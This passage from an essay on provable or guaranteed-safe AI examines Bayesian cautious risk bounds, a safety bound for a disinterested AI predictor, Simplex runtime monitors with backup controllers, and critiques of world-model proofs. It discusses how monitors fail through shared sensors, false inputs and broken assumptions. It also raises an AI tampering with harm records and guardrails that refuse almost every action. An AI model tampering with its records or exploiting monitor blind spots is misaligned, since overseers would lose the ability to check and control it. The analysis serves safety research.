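Exchangeability, the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new occasion from the past ones, is a strong assumption. It fails if the engineers collected their data in summer and the car drives in winter. The 95 per cent is also an average. If a tenth of all driving is in rain, the average could be 95 per cent even though the limit holds every time in dry weather and only half the time in rain. A miss rate of 5 per cent is far too high for a controller that takes ten steps a second, and a miss rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 past errors.

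Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a list of theories about the world. (Their "oracle" estimates probabilities and has nothing to do with blockchains.) The system gives each theory a probability and updates it as evidence arrives, using Bayes' rule. It does not know which theory is true, so it looks for one that is both plausible and pessimistic. Suppose a car has been driving on a road of unknown condition and is considering whether to keep its speed:

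| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Risk of a crash if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 90% | 0.01% |
| Damp road | 8% | 1% |
| Ice | 1.5% | 40% |
| Oil | 0.5% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 1.1 per cent. The cautious method goes down the list and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability down to that point. If α is 0.01, it keeps the first three theories and drops oil, whose probability of 0.5 per cent is less than a hundredth of the total. It then uses the highest remaining risk, 40 per cent, as the bound. If the car may accept a risk of up to 5 per cent, it could keep its speed based on the average but would have to slow down based on the cautious bound.

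Bengio and colleagues prove the following, where *p* is the probability that the system gave to the true theory before it saw any evidence:

```
If α < δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times:
true risk ≤ highest risk among the theories kept
```

Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that this probability ever falls below δ × *p* is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's probability stays above α. Because the probabilities down to any point on the list add up to at most 1, the method then keeps the true theory. The highest risk on the shortened list is therefore at least the true risk.

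The condition on α can make the bound very cautious. With δ at 5 per cent, an α of 0.01 works only if the true theory started with a probability of more than 20 per cent. If the ice theory is true and started at 10 per cent, α has to be below 0.005. The method then keeps the oil theory too, and the bound rises to 90 per cent. A system that considers millions of theories has to give most of them tiny starting probabilities, and may refuse almost everything.

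Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation. An agent chose among ten levers that gave rewards, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α close to 0, the cautious method rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent collected little reward. With α close to 1, the method rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as the plain average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action, because the risk over 25 such actions is 93 per cent.

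The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list. If the road is covered in wet leaves and no theory accounts for them, the true risk may be higher than every risk in the table. Evidence also cannot distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating tampering with the records as a harm, so that the AI avoids even the first instance of tampering, but this still requires someone to define tampering.

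A later paper deals with the possibility that the AI that estimates the risks is itself dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. They bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

```
P(dangerous) ≤ C × R
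```

The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and defines R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the factor by which training may increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards this. Both arguments are reasonable, but the paper does not measure R or C for a real system. The guarantee is also relative to what the data can teach. The paper acknowledges that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard is a separate question.

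### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can also let an unverified controller run and take over when it gets close to danger. Lui Sha pioneered this design, called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can vouch for, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can keep the system safe indefinitely:

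```
If every state that the high-performance controller's action could
lead to before the next check is recoverable, allow the action.
Otherwise, hand over to the safe controller.
```

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it never leaves the recoverable set. To enforce the following-distance rule, for example, a neural network can drive while the gap is above the minimum, and a simple program can brake when it isn't. Ammann points out that the monitor has to check only a step or two ahead, which is much easier than proving that the network will drive safely for an hour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also presents Simplex as a way to let a learned controller act freely only while the assumptions behind its approval hold.

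*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system for mobile robots that follow a path. The system had several safe controllers and computed the recoverable states for the current conditions. The robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when a neural network trained by imitation was driving. This is good evidence that the switching works for the faults they chose.

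For self-driving cars, the monitor also has to detect obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a monitor that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a classical algorithm instead of a neural network. An earlier analysis showed that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

```
y ≥ k × x + b
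```

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the monitor would be sure to detect an object 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared could then drive at up to 65 kilometres an hour. For an object 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed distance would be 20 metres and the limit 39 kilometres an hour. The guarantee excludes smaller and more distant objects openly, which is more than anyone can do for a neural network that usually detects them.

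In the older design, the monitor could only trigger a full stop. Bansal and colleagues have it send the network the constraint that a plan breaks, so the network can try again before the safe controller takes over. They prove that the resulting action is always safe, assuming among other things that the safety software "operates within its stated validity constraints". Rain, dirt and worn brakes can break that assumption.

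The monitor and the controller may also depend on the same sensors. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use lane positions from a neural network because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other, but they note that both may use the same sensor inputs. If mud covers a shared sensor, both can fail at once. A monitor cannot tell a safe state from a dangerous one if the two produce the same readings. With false inputs, a safety function can even cause the danger, as the stall protection did on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao.

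A monitor also has to detect a broken assumption early enough to act on it. A car may be able to measure how slippery the road is only when it brakes. By then it is already following 41 metres too closely, and the backup controller has to use the same brakes. A rain sensor would give an earlier but less direct warning, so the car could increase the gap before it has to brake.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) extends the idea of recoverable states to AI agents in general. It defines these states in terms of the AI's internal representation of its situation, which a decoder translates into states of the world. With this approach, a guardrail could correct a risky action instead of only refusing it. But the guarantee then depends on the decoder, whose error is much harder to measure than a lidar's.

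### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson objects that a strong proof about the world would need complete data about its initial state. To show how far off such data is, he cites a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that complete data would be necessary for a precise prediction, but not for a bound. The following-distance rule supports her, since it needs only two speeds, a gap and four constants. But her reply works only if small uncertainties stay small. If an uncertainty of 0.01 degrees doubles every hour, it exceeds 10 degrees after ten hours, and a sound model can then rule out almost nothing. Ammann accepts this limitation and recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic.

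Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, makes a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that with proofs that rely on a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time examining the threats directly. He is right that the problem moves, but the new problem can be easier. The RSS proof replaces the question of whether a car will ever hit the one in front with the question of whether it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, which engineers can answer for given conditions on a test track. For a DNA synthesizer, the new question is whether a model covers every way that a molecule can harm a person, which is hardly easier than the original question.

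Hatfield-Dodds has also called it risible to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and argued that runtime monitors would be pointless if we had a guarantee. The first claim is too strong, because a gap of 83 metres is both sound under its assumptions and usable on a motorway. The second leaves out the fact that the guarantee depends on conditions, some of which a monitor checks. He also complains that advocates use closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is necessary. This objection is harder to answer. Ammann responds that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially of critical infrastructure, and that she does not regard the approach as a complete solution.

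Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where a system may meet things its designers never thought of. A proof would require the system to have exactly the right level of uncertainty about a kangaroo or a new kind of scooter. The Future of Life Institute describes his work on getting AI systems to recognise an unfamiliar object instead of confidently mistaking it for a familiar one. He doubts that such recognition can ever be guaranteed. The Bayesian bound illustrates why, since it fails when the true theory is not on the list.

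A sound model can cover some things nobody has thought of. The following-distance rule holds whether the lead car brakes for a kangaroo or a scooter, because it assumes a limit on how hard that car brakes, whatever the reason. It does not hold if the lead car hits a wall and stops almost instantly, because *B* is then far above 8. Dietterich has suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", and would measure progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. In his talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), he also treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers look for anomalies and near misses and adapt the system. He warns elsewhere that budget cuts and staff turnover can undo a safe design. The rule's assumptions about braking, for example, hold only as long as somebody replaces the brake pads.

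Omohundro is more optimistic because he thinks physicists already have the laws they need. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. In principle, engineers could then prove their models sound by deriving them from those laws, which is Level 4 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. Critics reply that nobody derives engineering models this way. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and friction, often fitted to measurements. One critic doubts that an expert who knew only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes under high pressure.

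Both sides can be right, because knowing the complete laws of physics is not enough to determine the present state of a particular brake pad, and does not give us a practical way to calculate the laws' consequences. Physics is most useful here when it sets a limit that holds regardless of the details. Conservation of energy limits how fast the tank can warm up, and the speed of light limits how far away a chip can be, but no comparable law limits how much harm a protein can do.

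The defenders' most general argument is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. Ammann doubts that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than rival approaches, or more contentious ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects world models because they might be wrong. But it doesn't establish that a particular model is good enough, and a proof can require much stronger assumptions than a more modest claim. For example, it takes much less to support the claim that a car has driven a million miles without a crash than the claim that it will never cause one.

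Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their effects. They conclude that sufficiently accurate world models are possible, since such an AI would have one. But an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own model could be excellent for its purposes and still be unsound, and people might be unable to read it.
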